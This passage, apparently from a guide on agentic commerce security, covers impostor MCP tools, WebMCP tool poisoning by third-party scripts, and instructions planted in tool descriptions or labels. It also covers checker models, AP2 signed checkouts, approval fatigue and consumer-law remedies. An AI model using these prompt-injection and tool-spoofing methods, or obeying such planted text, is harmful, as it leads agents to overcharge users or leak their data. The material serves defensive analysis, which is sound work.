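An agent connected to several servers may find two tools that claim to do the same job. Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, tested whether models pick the right provider. A legitimate server offered a tool for fetching and storing a dataset. An impostor's server offered another tool, and the researchers varied its name, description and inputs in twelve combinations. Each of five models handled 50 requests per combination. The table shows how often the models picked the impostor's tool in four of the twelve combinations.

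| Model | Name copied | Name and description copied | Name, description and inputs copied | Only inputs copied, with a similar description that claimed official approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 0% | 84% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2% | 0% | 100% | 4% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20% |

Copying a tool's name alone fooled hardly any models. Copying its inputs made the difference, probably because a model won't choose a tool that has nowhere to put the information in the request. An impostor can easily copy both the name and the inputs, since any agent can read them.

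When every visible field is the same, a model has no good way to choose, so picking the right tool half the time would be a fair result. Three models picked the impostor every time, perhaps because of its tool's position in the list. These figures show that the models usually picked a tool when they should have asked the user, not that they prefer impostors. Claude Sonnet 5 did ask in 94 per cent of those cases. Asking is the right response for a purchase, but the user can answer only if the agent shows something that differs between the two tools, such as a verified web address.

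Anbiaee and colleagues tested only one task, and the rates may differ for purchases, but their remedy should still apply. The agent's software should identify each tool by its verified provider as well as its name, and enforce this itself instead of relying on the model to do so. A user who asks to book with the hotel then gets the hotel's `book_room`, even if other tools have the same name.

Shared tool names are common. Wang and colleagues counted 7,894 cases of repeated names in their collection of 10,831 servers. Most of these are surely innocent, because many developers call a search tool "search". A second `book_room` for the same hotel might also belong to an honest travel agency. The guest still needs to know which tool the agent used, since the agency may have its own fee and cancellation terms.

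With WebMCP, the browser can identify the site a tool comes from, but not which script on the page registered it. A shop's page often runs code from advertising and analytics companies with the same authority as the shop's own. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, had such a script register a false tool before the shop could register the real one under the same name. All three models tested called the false tool in every run. The agents then completed only 17 per cent of their tasks, so a user might notice that something was wrong. The researchers also tried a less conspicuous method, adding a tool whose description included an instruction to call it before a legitimate step. This worked in 59 per cent of runs, and the agents still completed 81 per cent of their tasks.

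In *WebMCP-Phalanx*, the same researchers proposed that the browser give each script a credential for the tools it registers. This stopped other scripts from replacing or removing those tools, and the success rate of such attacks fell from 100 per cent to zero. But the credential "proves continuous possession, not identity", the researchers write, so a malicious script that registers a name first also receives a valid one.

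### What directories require

Open registries require little from publishers. The official MCP registry checks that publishers control the account or web address in their server's name but leaves security scanning to others. According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, the security company OX submitted a harmless test package to 11 registries, and nine accepted it without a security review.

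Afsar drew 400 servers at random from the official registry and got 195 of them to run. None of the 2,766 tools on those servers had a seriously malformed input schema, probably because standard software generates the schemas. But 59 per cent of the tools had no annotations, which are optional, and 122 of the servers used none. *mcp registry census*, a count from late August 2026, found eight entries that still contained the template's sample description.

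The AI companies' own directories are stricter. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's submission guidelines for ChatGPT apps required accurate tool names, descriptions and annotations. They prohibited descriptions that try to make the model prefer an app to its rivals, and limited data requests to what a task needs. OpenAI could reject an app if its description of a tool's behaviour was unclear or incomplete. Developers had to supply a test account, and changing a published tool's name, description or inputs required a new review.

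Anthropic's directory policy from the same period was similar. It required descriptions to match what the tools did, with no hidden or missing functions, and required tools to have the applicable annotations. It also excluded servers that make financial transactions for users, which avoids the hardest cases but leaves buyers without a reviewed list of shops.

As written, these rules cover several faults that researchers have measured, including sales talk in descriptions and excessive requests for data. It is harder to know how well reviewers enforce them, and without published error rates, outsiders can't tell how many misleading descriptions get through. A reviewer with a test account sees what the developer has prepared for test accounts, and a seller that can recognise a reviewer can behave well until the review ends. Freezing the description prevents the seller from rewriting it later,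 but the seller can still change what its server does.

A label is no substitute for such figures. In the MCPDiff study by Li and colleagues, only 17 of the 41 servers in the "Official" category (41.5 per cent) fully matched their documentation, compared with 52 per cent of the whole sample. On the marketplace mcpmarket, 22 per cent of servers matched on less than 80 per cent of their features, about twice the share on mcp_world. These two marketplaces may attract different kinds of server, so the gap doesn't prove that one reviews them better.

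### Why many listed servers can't be tested

A registry that wanted to test its listings would find that many of them don't work. These are the outcomes for the 400 servers that Afsar drew, all of them packages for a user's own machine:

| Outcome | Servers |
|---|---|
| Ran | 195 |
| Failed to start or respond | 150 |
| Needed a password or access key | 53 |
| Package no longer available | 2 |

Afsar tried each server once, without repairing anything, so some of the 150 might have worked on a second attempt. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of the local open-source servers written in Python started, but only 12 per cent of those written in Rust. Chen, An and colleagues used a team of AI agents to repair servers that would not run, but could still test only 37,288 of 64,611.

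Studies of working servers therefore describe the healthier part of the market. When Afsar applied the same test to 24 well-known servers, two-thirds ran and fewer of their tools lacked annotations. A registry that audited only its popular listings would overestimate the quality of the rest.

Remote servers need no installation, but an auditor usually needs an account and, for a shop, may also need to spend money. Some servers are also short-lived. Afsar cites an audit by Padilla in which 42 per cent of the internet-facing servers disappeared within three days.

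A directory can solve much of this by requiring a working test account for listing, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Open registries could reasonably label every server either "tested on" with a date or "not tested". That would take far less work than a full review, and an agent could use the label to decide how much to check for itself.

### Who pays the checker

A directory has good reason to keep out dishonest sellers, because users who lose money may leave. It also has reasons to be lenient, because a longer list of shops attracts more users, and a directory that takes a share of each sale earns nothing from a seller it rejects. When OpenAI introduced checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it said merchants would pay a small fee on completed purchases.

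Suppose a directory takes a 2 per cent commission. It earns $8.70 if the user books the first hotel at $435 and $8.10 if the user books the second at $405. The difference is small, but over millions of bookings it gives the directory a reason not to look very hard for fees that appear late in the booking. A directory that also sells prominent positions, or competes with the shops it lists, has a stronger motive. Airlines that owned reservation systems competed with other airlines listed there, and they pushed those rivals' flights down the screen.

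Seals from outside certifiers can mislead an agent. TRUSTe sold seals to websites that it certified as meeting its privacy standards. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, so an agent that treated the seal as a good sign would have been led towards worse sites. This may be because dubious sites had more to gain from a seal and TRUSTe did not screen them out. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission said that TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual recheck more than 1,000 times.

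Changing how checkers are paid can make them more honest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random to some of the plants, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less.

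Directories could copy most of this. An outside body could draw a random sample of listings each month, pay for tests of them from a common fund, and publish how often the directory's reviewers had been wrong. Sellers would have no say in who tested them. Large directories would have to agree, and they have little reason to unless buyers or regulators insist.

Shi and colleagues make the more modest recommendation that registries require evidence that a description matches its code, show the result to users and reject clear mismatches. Going by DCIChecker's error rates, a registry that automatically rejected every flagged tool in their study would have turned away about 76 sound tools and admitted about 378 inconsistent ones. Having a person review the 1,907 flags first would avoid most of the unfair rejections, but the registry would still need complaints from buyers to catch the mismatches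 that DCIChecker missed.

### The first hotel applies to a directory

Suppose the invented hotel applies to a directory that runs all these checks. The hotel's signature is valid, its web address is its own and no other provider uses its name. If the hotel shows its code, the reviewer finds that `book_room` charges the card but its description doesn't mention this. The hotel corrects the description in five minutes, but the guest still doesn't learn about the fee until after paying.

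To catch the fee, the reviewer has to make a booking with the test account and compare the amounts the tools show, which are $360 before the booking and $435 after it. The directory, unlike a single buyer, can then refuse to list the hotel until `search_rooms` and `select_room` include every mandatory charge, which would benefit every later guest.

This works only if the test account charges the same fees as a real one. If the hotel has left the $25 fee out of its test data, the reviewer sees $360 both times and approves the listing. The directory would discover the fee only from guests' receipts, so it should ask for those too.

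## Checking the deal before committing

A directory can approve the first hotel and still miss its $25 fee, so the agent has to check the deal before it books. If the agent finds a mistake before a certain point, the user can back out without losing anything.

The last moment to back out for free depends on the purchase and can come after payment. The second hotel charges $405 and refunds it in full until Tuesday at 3 p.m., so its guest can still undo a mistaken booking after paying. If the first hotel refunds nothing, the last free moment there is just before the agent calls `book_room`, because that call charges the card. With a free trial, it is the day before the paid subscription begins. The agent should work out this moment for each purchase and make its most careful checks before then. At the second hotel, it should check once before booking and again on Tuesday morning, when the user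 learns whether the trip is going ahead.

### Labels that may add caution but not remove it

Sellers can use annotations to mark the calls that need care. In its guide for websites that use WebMCP, Chrome for Developers (2026) describes three:

| Annotation | Meaning | What the agent can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | Call it without asking the user |
| `consequentialHint` | The tool does something important or irreversible, such as booking travel | Ask the user first |
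| `untrustedContentHint` | The reply may include other people's text, such as reviews | Treat that text as data, not as instructions |

MCP has a slightly different set of labels, which cover whether a tool only reads data, whether it can destroy something, whether an agent can safely repeat a call, and whether the tool deals with outside systems. If a tool has no labels, the agent should assume the worst on all four points, so in principle a label can only make the agent less careful. Such a label is of little use when it comes from a seller the agent has no reason to trust.

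According to a post on MCP's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how an agent could use a label that it can't trust. The developers compromised by calling every label a hint and letting each agent's builder decide how much weight to give it. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, gives a stricter rule: never base decisions about using a tool on labels from an untrusted server.

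Chrome's advice is looser. Its guide for agent developers recommends assuming that a tool changes something unless its description or `readOnlyHint` clearly states otherwise (Chrome for Developers, 2026). A seller can therefore avoid the agent's caution by labeling a tool read-only. The example agent that Chrome for Developers (2026) offers to website owners "always trusts" annotations, which is fine for testing your own site but not for shopping on someone else's. The documentation of agent-browser, a program that lets agents operate a browser, has a better rule. A page can't bypass the agent's own confirmation step by claiming that a tool is read-only or that the user has already consented.

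The agent can first judge for itself whether to ask the user about a call, then check whether the seller has labelled the tool as consequential. It asks if either check gives a reason to, so a label can add a question but not remove one. Sellers have little reason to label a harmless tool as consequential, since the extra question may lose them the sale. They have more reason to leave the label off a tool that charges a card, so the agent should infer nothing from a missing label.

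Even an accurate read-only label covers only part of the risk. `search_rooms` changes nothing, but the hotel still receives whatever the agent types into it. The MCP post recommends firm controls, such as network restrictions, wherever safety depends on a label being true. In a purchase, the simplest firm control is to withhold the card until the user has approved a total.

### Who should ask the user?

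Since at least December 2025, the W3C group that develops WebMCP has debated who should ask the user to confirm. If the website and the agent both ask, the user answers the same question twice. If the browser asks on the website's behalf, the seller's words may appear in a dialog that people trust. According to W3C's minutes from that month, Johann Hofmann of Google suggested that the specification could require consent without prescribing what the dialog looks like.

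According to W3C minutes, the group discussed in May 2026 which actions an agent needs to ask the user about. Hofmann favoured marking whether an action is reversible, because people like to explore software by trying things and undoing them. An agent could then draft an email without asking, but not send it. An invitation that appears in other people's calendars was harder to classify.

Dominic Farolino proposed that a website should declare, when it registers a tool, that the tool needs the user's involvement. Farolino also thought the tool's description might be enough to explain the stakes. Hofmann thought a description wasn't enough, because a builder who doesn't fully trust the model wants a label that ordinary software can act on, for example by hiding risky tools from the model. Victor Huang objected to pushing websites to ask the user directly, since the user may already have settled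 the matter with the agent. Benjamin VanderSloot worried that an abusive site could keep "hammering away" at the user. The group agreed only to identify use cases for the labels, though Chrome's guide listed `consequentialHint` by September.

A month later the group considered three ways for a tool to get an answer from the user. The page can prompt the user, the agent can display a form, or the user can open a separate web address. The group decided to specify the page prompt first, according to W3C.

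A question on the seller's page does little to protect a buyer from the seller. As Brandon Walderman explained in the May meeting, the agent may see only the final result of the call and not know that the page asked anything. The hotel also chooses the wording, so it could ask "Complete your reservation?" without mentioning the fee. The agent should ask its own question before any payment. Its software can build the question from a few fixed items, such as the seller's web address, the total, any repeated charges and the last date for a refund, and leave out the seller's prose. The user may then have to confirm twice, which is acceptable for a $435 charge but would soon become annoying if it happened every time the agent put something in a basket.

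### A checker that does not read the seller's page

Before the agent troubles the user, a second model can check the call. Chrome has had such a checker, the User Alignment Critic, since late 2025. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes how it works:

1. The main model reads the web page and proposes an action.
2. The critic receives the user's goal and a short description of the action, but not the page's text.
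3. The critic approves the action or vetoes it.
4. After a veto, the main model makes a new plan. If it keeps failing, it can hand control back to the user.

The critic never reads the page, so instructions hidden there can't reach it directly. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) says that Google uses the critic with auto browse, Chrome's feature for delegating tasks, and that the agent also stops for a person's approval before a financial transaction. Neither account gives the critic's error rate. Google offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach of Chrome's agent security.

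For WebMCP, Chrome advises builders to compare the user's request with the tool's name and the inputs the agent plans to send. But the seller wrote the tool's name and the names of its inputs, so the comparison still includes some of the seller's text. Huang's weather tool, for example, carried its malicious instruction in its name. A safer design would have the agent's own software describe the call using facts the seller doesn't control, such as the web address that will receive the call, the values the agent will send, and whether the agent will attach a payment method.

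The checker would handle the hotel's possible tricks like this:

| What the hotel does | Does the checker catch it? |
|---|---|
| Instructs the agent to call `join_club` | Yes, because the user didn't ask for a membership |
| Sets breakfast to "yes" by default in the schema | Yes, if the agent's software writes the default into the call before the check |
| Requires a date of birth | Usually, because the call contains it |
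| Gives the name `check_availability` to a tool that books a room | No, because checking availability fits the request |
| Adds $75 inside `book_room` | No, because the call contains no price |
| Offers no way to cancel | No, because nothing in the call shows the gap |
| Wins the agent over with praise | No, because booking this hotel also fits the request |

The checker helps against a hotel that manipulates what the agent sends, but it does little about what the hotel does after receiving the call. A booking tool that is named like an availability check is less dangerous if the agent controls the card, since the checker should veto an availability check with a payment method attached. The hotel could still use the call to make a reservation that the guest has to pay for on arrival.

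The builder can also give the checker the total the hotel quoted and the total it now demands. It is hard to hide an instruction in a bare number. This check comes closer to the separate layer of checks that Jones asked for.

### Sending only what the task needs

Chrome's guide also recommends that the critic allow personal data in a call only when it is "strictly required for the tool to function." The hotel can get around this by making date of birth a compulsory input, so `book_room` won't work without it. The agent should instead share only the personal data that the user's task needs.

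An agent can decide this before it opens the hotel's site:

| Call | Send | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| `search_rooms` | Dates, number of guests, type of room | Name, spending limit |
| `select_room` | Chosen room, dates | Purpose of the trip, chance of cancelling |
| `book_room` | Guest's name, contact address, payment method | Date of birth, home address, optional notes |

If the hotel insists on something in the last column, the agent should ask the user, since there may be a legal reason for it. For example, some countries require hotels to record guests' identity documents. The agent should be particularly careful with the spending limit, because a hotel that knows the user will pay up to $420 has less reason to offer a room for $405.

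The card number doesn't need to reach the model. In the W3C discussion in June, Walderman pointed out that if the agent displays a form, the agent's software can read the answers even when the model doesn't receive them. If the user instead opens a separate web page and types the card number there, the number doesn't pass through the agent. The user then has to check that the page's address belongs to the hotel or its payment company.

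The Model Context Protocol specification recommends showing users the inputs before sending them. This makes sense when a call contains something that isn't in the agent's list, but it would be tedious for every search.

### A signed checkout, step by step

Google's payment protocol, AP2, uses signatures to fix what the parties agreed. Besides the agent and the seller, a purchase involves a credential provider, which supplies the payment method, and the seller's payment processor. The user gives approval on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen that must run on ordinary code rather than a language model. AP2's *Flow Examples* describes a purchase with the user present. Applied to the hotel, it works like this:

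1. The agent chooses a room, and the hotel signs a checkout that contains the details of the purchase.
2. The agent selects a payment method and prepares two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the user is buying, and the payment mandate covers how the user pays. A hash of the hotel's signed checkout links the two, so a thief can't attach the payment to a different purchase.
3. The trusted screen shows the mandates to the user, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The screen then signs both.
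4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the hotel. The hotel checks that the mandate matches its current checkout and requests payment.
6. The payment processor checks the payment mandate and signs a payment receipt. The hotel signs a checkout receipt.

A user who will be away signs "open" mandates in advance. These contain the agent's public key and limits on the purchase instead of its final details. The agent later signs the final mandates with its secret key and presents them with the open ones.

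AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines two limits on the purchase: a list of permitted sellers and a list of acceptable items with quantities. Its example permits one pair of gold trainers from one shop and expires after an hour. AP2's open payment mandate can add a budget and a list of permitted payment methods. Neither checkout limit covers refunds or cancellation, the terms that matter most to a user who may cancel on Tuesday. Developers can add new kinds of limit, but the parties that check them have to support them.

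How well a limit works also depends on who checks it. The credential provider checks the budget, so a hotel can't simply ignore it. But the hotel itself checks whether the basket contains only items on the user's list. If a dishonest hotel persuades the agent to sign for breakfast as well, no independent party has to compare the basket with that list before payment. The agent's software should make that comparison before it signs.

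AP2 also limits what each party learns. It can replace an entry in a mandate with a hash of that entry and a random value, and the agent reveals only the entries each check requires. If the user permits both hotels, the first hotel can confirm that it is on the list without learning the other's name. The random value keeps the hotel from guessing the hidden entry by hashing the names of likely competitors.

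UCP offers a comparable flow by adding AP2's mandates to its own checkout. The seller and the agent's platform each publish a list of the features they support. If both lists include mandates, several rules in UCP become compulsory:

1. The seller signs every checkout reply.
2. The agent's platform verifies the signature before it shows the checkout to the user.
3. The seller refuses to complete the purchase without a checkout mandate.
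4. The seller verifies the mandate with a public key, which comes either from the agent's platform or from the user's payment credential.

These rules apply only if both sides support mandates. When they apply, the agent gets a signed record of the seller's replies. If the hotel signs one checkout reply with a total of $360 and a later one with $435, the agent can prove that the hotel raised the price, even if the hotel denies it.

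### What signatures and receipts prove

AP2's checkout receipt contains the result, the issuer, the time, a hash of the mandate and, if the purchase succeeded, an order number. Combined with the mandates, it shows that the hotel accepted this particular checkout, but not that the room matches its description or that the guest got the room.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* allows the company that provides the agent to sign the mandate with its own key, so a mandate can be valid without the user's signature. The signature then proves only that the company vouched for the user's approval.

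A valid signature also doesn't make the terms fair or complete, because AP2 leaves the contents of the checkout to the seller and the commerce protocol. The first hotel could sign a checkout for $435 with no cancellation terms, or sign one for $360 and collect the other $75 at the front desk. AP2's security guidance says that the seller's signature "ensures the integrity of the offering", which means only that nobody has altered the offer since the seller signed it. If the checkout links to a refund policy, the signature protects the link but not the page behind it, which the hotel can change after signing.

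Signing still helps a buyer who gets the right terms into the document. The example checkout for the gold trainers includes "30-day returns", so the shop couldn't later deny promising this. An agent should ask the hotel to include the refund deadline and any amount due on arrival. If the hotel won't, the agent should save a copy of the published policy and assume that any terms still missing are unfavourable.

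In security tests published in early 2026, Tanusree Debi and Wentian Zhu found weaknesses in the decisions that a shopping agent built on AP2 makes before it signs. Simple planted prompts could change how the agent ranked products and make it reveal the user's sensitive data. If a user approved a product that the agent had ranked first because of a planted prompt, every signature would still be valid.

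AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, the use of planted text to take control of a model, and it treats every agent as a possible attacker. If an agent chooses badly, the user's limits cap the loss, but a user with a budget of $420 can still lose $420 on a terrible room. To prevent duplicate purchases, AP2 relies on the part of the agent that a language model runs to avoid approving two purchases with one open mandate. Planted text can mislead that part, and AP2 lets credential providers and processors decide whether to reject the duplicate.

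### When a question is worth asking

Asking the user before every purchase would be safe but irritating. Let p be the chance that the user doesn't want the purchase, L the loss if the agent goes ahead anyway, and c the cost of interrupting the user. If the user would always notice the mistake, the agent should ask when

p × L > c

Suppose an interruption costs the user $1 worth of time and attention, and an unwanted booking would waste the full $435:

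| Chance that the booking is unwanted | Expected loss without asking | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $8.70 | Ask |
| 0.23% | $1.00 | Either |
| 0.1% | $0.44 | Don't ask |

The loss is often smaller than the price. If the user wants the room but not the mandatory fee, the loss is $75, and asking is worthwhile only if the chance of such a fee is above about 1.3 per cent. At the second hotel, a mistaken booking costs almost nothing if somebody notices it before Tuesday afternoon.

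No agent can estimate p to a tenth of a per cent, and a model that has just read the hotel's sales copy may be too confident. Ordinary code can instead look for warning signs, such as a changed total, missing refund terms, a repeated charge or a seller the user has never dealt with. The calculation is more useful to the builder, who can use records of past purchases to decide which of these signs should trigger a question.

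### Approval fatigue

People who get too many requests for approval start to accept them without reading. If the user catches a share r of the mistakes the agent asks about, the agent should ask when r × p × L > c, where p is the chance of a mistake, L is the loss it would cause and c is the cost of interrupting the user. With a 2 per cent chance of an unwanted $435 charge, a question is worth $4.35 if the user catches half of the mistakes. If the user catches only a tenth, it is worth $0.87, which is less than the interruption costs.

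Unnecessary questions can therefore ruin a necessary one. Suppose a user who gets one question per booking catches 90 per cent of mistakes, but a user who gets ten catches only half. All the risk is in the question about payment:

| Questions per booking | Loss avoided | Cost of interruptions | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 × $8.70 = $7.83 | $1 | $6.83 |
| 10 | 0.5 × $8.70 = $4.35 | $10 | −$5.65 |

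The attention rates are invented, but people do ignore some warnings much more than others. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt published a study of more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users clicked through about 70 per cent of the warnings about faulty website certificates but less than a quarter of those about malware or phishing, probably because certificate warnings were so often false alarms. The evidence from agents is harder to interpret. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission requests, but they may have stopped reading them, or nearly all the requests may have been fine.

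A seller could make the problem worse by marking every tool as consequential, so that the user is tired of confirming by the time the payment comes up. Browsers already hide or automatically refuse permission requests that would be a nuisance, as W3C notes in its description of browser permissions. An agent can also limit how many confirmation requests one seller may trigger, and stop the purchase when the seller exceeds the limit. It must not approve the remaining requests itself.

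AP2's open mandates also reduce the number of questions, because the user approves a set of limits once. If a later purchase doesn't clearly fit those limits, the seller or the credential provider can return an error that returns the decision to the user. Open mandates work well for a repeat order of printer paper but are riskier for a hotel with unknown fees, because the user sets the limits before anyone has seen the final terms.

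### The hotel's final total

Suppose the first hotel adopts AP2 and sends a signed checkout before it charges the card. The user has set a limit of $420, and the hotel's last quote was $360 for three nights.

| Check | What the agent finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Annotations | No `consequentialHint` on `book_room` | Ask anyway, because the call spends money |
| Checker model | Right hotel, dates and room | Approve |
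| Personal data | Name, contact address and payment method only | Approve |
| Signature | Valid | Approve |
| Spending limit | $435 against $420 | Stop, $15 too high |
| Last quote | $435 against $360 | Stop, $75 too high |
| Refund terms | Not stated | Assume no refund |

Neither the checker model nor the signature stopped the booking. If the user had set a limit of $450, the spending limit wouldn't have stopped it either, and only a comparison with the earlier quote would have exposed the fee. That comparison takes one line of ordinary code. The agent can then ask the user: "This hotel quoted $360 but is now charging $435, with no stated refund. The other hotel costs $405 and you can cancel for free until Tuesday at 3 p.m. Which would you like?"

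If the hotel doesn't use signed checkouts, `book_room` charges the card before it returns the total, so the agent can't check the total before paying. The agent can refuse to book, or pay with a single-use card number limited to $360, so that the bank should decline a charge of $435. The bank would also decline a temporary deposit that an honest hotel needed on top of the price, so the agent should ask about deposits first. Neither the card limit nor a signed total of $360 would stop the hotel from demanding the $75 in cash on arrival. The agent could have learned about that demand in advance only from other guests' records or the hotel's published terms.

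## What to do after being misled

Suppose none of these checks stopped the booking, and the first hotel charged the user's card $435 for a room it had quoted at $360. The user can ask the hotel for the $75 back, dispute the charge with the card issuer, report the tool to the directory that listed it, and complain to a regulator or sue. All of these options depend on records the agent makes when it books, because the hotel can rewrite its tool descriptions afterward.

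### What the agent should have saved

| Record | What it shows about the booking |
|---|---|
| The user's instructions | A limit of $420 and no extras |
| The tool descriptions, as the agent read them | `book_room` mentioned neither a charge nor a fee |
| Each call, with its inputs | The agent asked for three nights and added nothing |
| Each reply, with its time | $360 before the booking, $435 only after it |
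| The receipt and card statement | The hotel took $435 |
| The hotel's published terms on that day | Whether the fee or a refund policy appeared anywhere |

The agent's software should write this log because a model's own account is unreliable, as Liu's cancellation test showed. The log needs the full text of each description, since a hash can only confirm a text someone already has. It should leave out the card number.

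The hotel may claim that the user edited the log. If the hotel signed its replies, the signatures would show whether they had been changed. If it didn't, the agent can send a hash of the log to an independent timestamping service on the day of the booking. The timestamp proves that the log existed before the dispute, but not that it is accurate.

Six banks have asked for similar records of what the customer asked for, what authority the customer gave, and what happened before and after payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may currently see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

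### Asking the hotel first

The hotel can fix the problem fastest, so the user, or the agent with the user's permission, should first send it the quote, the charge and a request for $75 by a certain date. This also prepares for later steps, because in the US a credit card holder must generally have tried in good faith to settle a complaint with the seller before holding the card issuer to it.

A user who wants to cancel should do so at once, because a guest who stays in the room will find it harder to reject the price. Buyers in the EU and UK can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days, but this right doesn't cover hotel rooms booked for specific dates. The US has no general right to withdraw from online purchases. The user therefore has to rely on a refund policy or a fault by the hotel.

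If a chatbot answers for the hotel, the agent should save its replies too. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after the airline's chatbot wrongly said that the passenger could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), likewise tells businesses that they are as responsible for an AI agent's actions as for an employee's.

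### Disputing the card charge

In September 2026, six banks, including NatWest and Bank of America, warned that agentic shopping was developing faster than consumer protection. They wrote that customers "are not sure whether they will be protected" (Reuters, 2026, carried by The Express Tribune as *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks*). They also warned that agents might steer users towards payment methods with weaker protection.

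Several US banks have since told customers to expect little help. Digital Royalty's *US Banks Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) quotes new terms from Citi. If a customer gives an outside agent a bank login, Citi will treat whatever the agent does with it as "authorized by You", even if the login is later leaked. PNC and Citizens issued similar warnings the same week. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that regulators are examining whether such policies are unfair.

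Those terms cover bank logins, not a card number that an agent gives to a hotel. But people apply the same reasoning to cards. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* compares an agent to a person who borrows your card, and says the bank would therefore treat a wrong purchase as your responsibility.

This comparison treats two complaints as one. The first is that nobody had permission to pay, which will usually fail if the user gave the agent permission. The second is that the seller charged the wrong amount or misdescribed the purchase. People who book a hotel themselves also authorise the payment, and they can still dispute a wrong charge. Visa and Mastercard have separate dispute categories for fraud, wrong amounts, services that don't match their description, and refunds that never arrive. The user should pick the one that fits, because a claim of fraud would be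 untrue here and the hotel could easily rebut it with the guest's name and dates.

A dispute over a US credit card charge goes roughly like this:

1. The user writes to the card issuer, within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge, and encloses the evidence.
2. The issuer chooses a category and reclaims the money through the hotel's bank.
3. The hotel accepts this or contests it with evidence of its own.
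4. If the two banks still disagree, the card network decides.

The hotel's best evidence is the reply that gave the charge as $435, especially if the guest then stayed. The user can best answer this with the saved timestamps, which show that the reply came after the payment and that the only earlier total was $360.

The type of card also affects the user's rights, so an agent that picks a payment method to save a dollar may give up a right worth several hundred dollars. US debit card law covers unauthorised and incorrect transfers but gives no general right to dispute a disappointing purchase, so the user depends more on the card network's rules. In the UK, a credit card issuer is liable alongside the seller for misrepresentation or breach of contract on purchases priced above £100 and up to £30,000.

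The position is less clear if the agent itself made the mistake. American Express says it will cover errors involving an AI agent, according to American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce*. Kiplinger calls Amex the only card provider to do so, but Kiplinger's advice comes largely from the head of one identity-verification company. Amex might still decide that a hidden hotel fee is the hotel's error, not the agent's. Visa (2026) lists how dispute processes must change as an open question. EMVCo (2026), which manages technical standards for cards, has published a draft framework for agents' payments, but how to establish that a consumer delegated a purchase is still a main concern.

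Paying by bank transfer can leave the user less protected. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* describes a gap in the UK's rules. A customer can consent to payments in advance, so a bank can argue that an agent's payment was authorised. A separate scheme for scam victims covers conduct meant to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", but it is unclear whether that includes deceiving the consumer's software. The scheme probably wouldn't cover a fee dispute with a real hotel in any case.

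### Reporting the tool

A directory can seldom return the user's money, but reporting the tool to it can protect later guests. The report should contain the description, the calls and both totals, so that a reviewer can repeat the booking. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025) bind developers who connect their services to ChatGPT through MCP servers, which gives OpenAI a contract to enforce. In the EU, services that host other people's content must let anyone report illegal content to them, and a directory of tools is probably one of these services.

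Regulators rarely settle individual complaints, but they can act against sellers that refunds alone won't deter. Suppose the hotel overcharges 1,000 guests by $75 each and one in twenty complains. If it refunds everyone who complains, it pays back $3,750 and keeps $71,250. The practice becomes unprofitable only if a regulator fines the hotel or orders it to refund every guest.

### US law and the Amazon Prime settlement

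The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Individuals can't sue under this federal law, but most states have similar laws that let them.

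Since May 2025, a US rule has also required businesses that display a price for short-term lodging to show the total clearly, including mandatory fees. The first hotel's $120 price would break this rule on an ordinary web page. The hotel might argue that a tool's reply is not a display to consumers, but this defence is weak because the reply is meant to sell a room to a consumer.

The Amazon Prime case shows how much a dark pattern can cost a seller. In 2023 the FTC sued Amazon for enrolling people in Prime without proper consent and making it hard for them to leave. The agency alleged that the cancellation process, which Amazon called "Iliad" internally, took four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. In September 2025 the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law on online subscriptions by collecting billing details before it disclosed the terms. Days later, during the trial, Amazon settled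 for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. The total included a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds.

The judge's ruling about timing would matter for a tool such as `join_club` if it took a card number before mentioning a yearly charge. The settlement also requires Amazon to let customers cancel by the same method they used to join. If other sellers had to follow that rule, a magazine with a `subscribe` tool would need an `unsubscribe` tool, but the settlement binds only Amazon. A federal appeals court struck down the FTC's broader "click-to-cancel" rule on procedural grounds in July 2025, though the older law still requires a simple way to stop recurring charges.

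### European law, in force and planned

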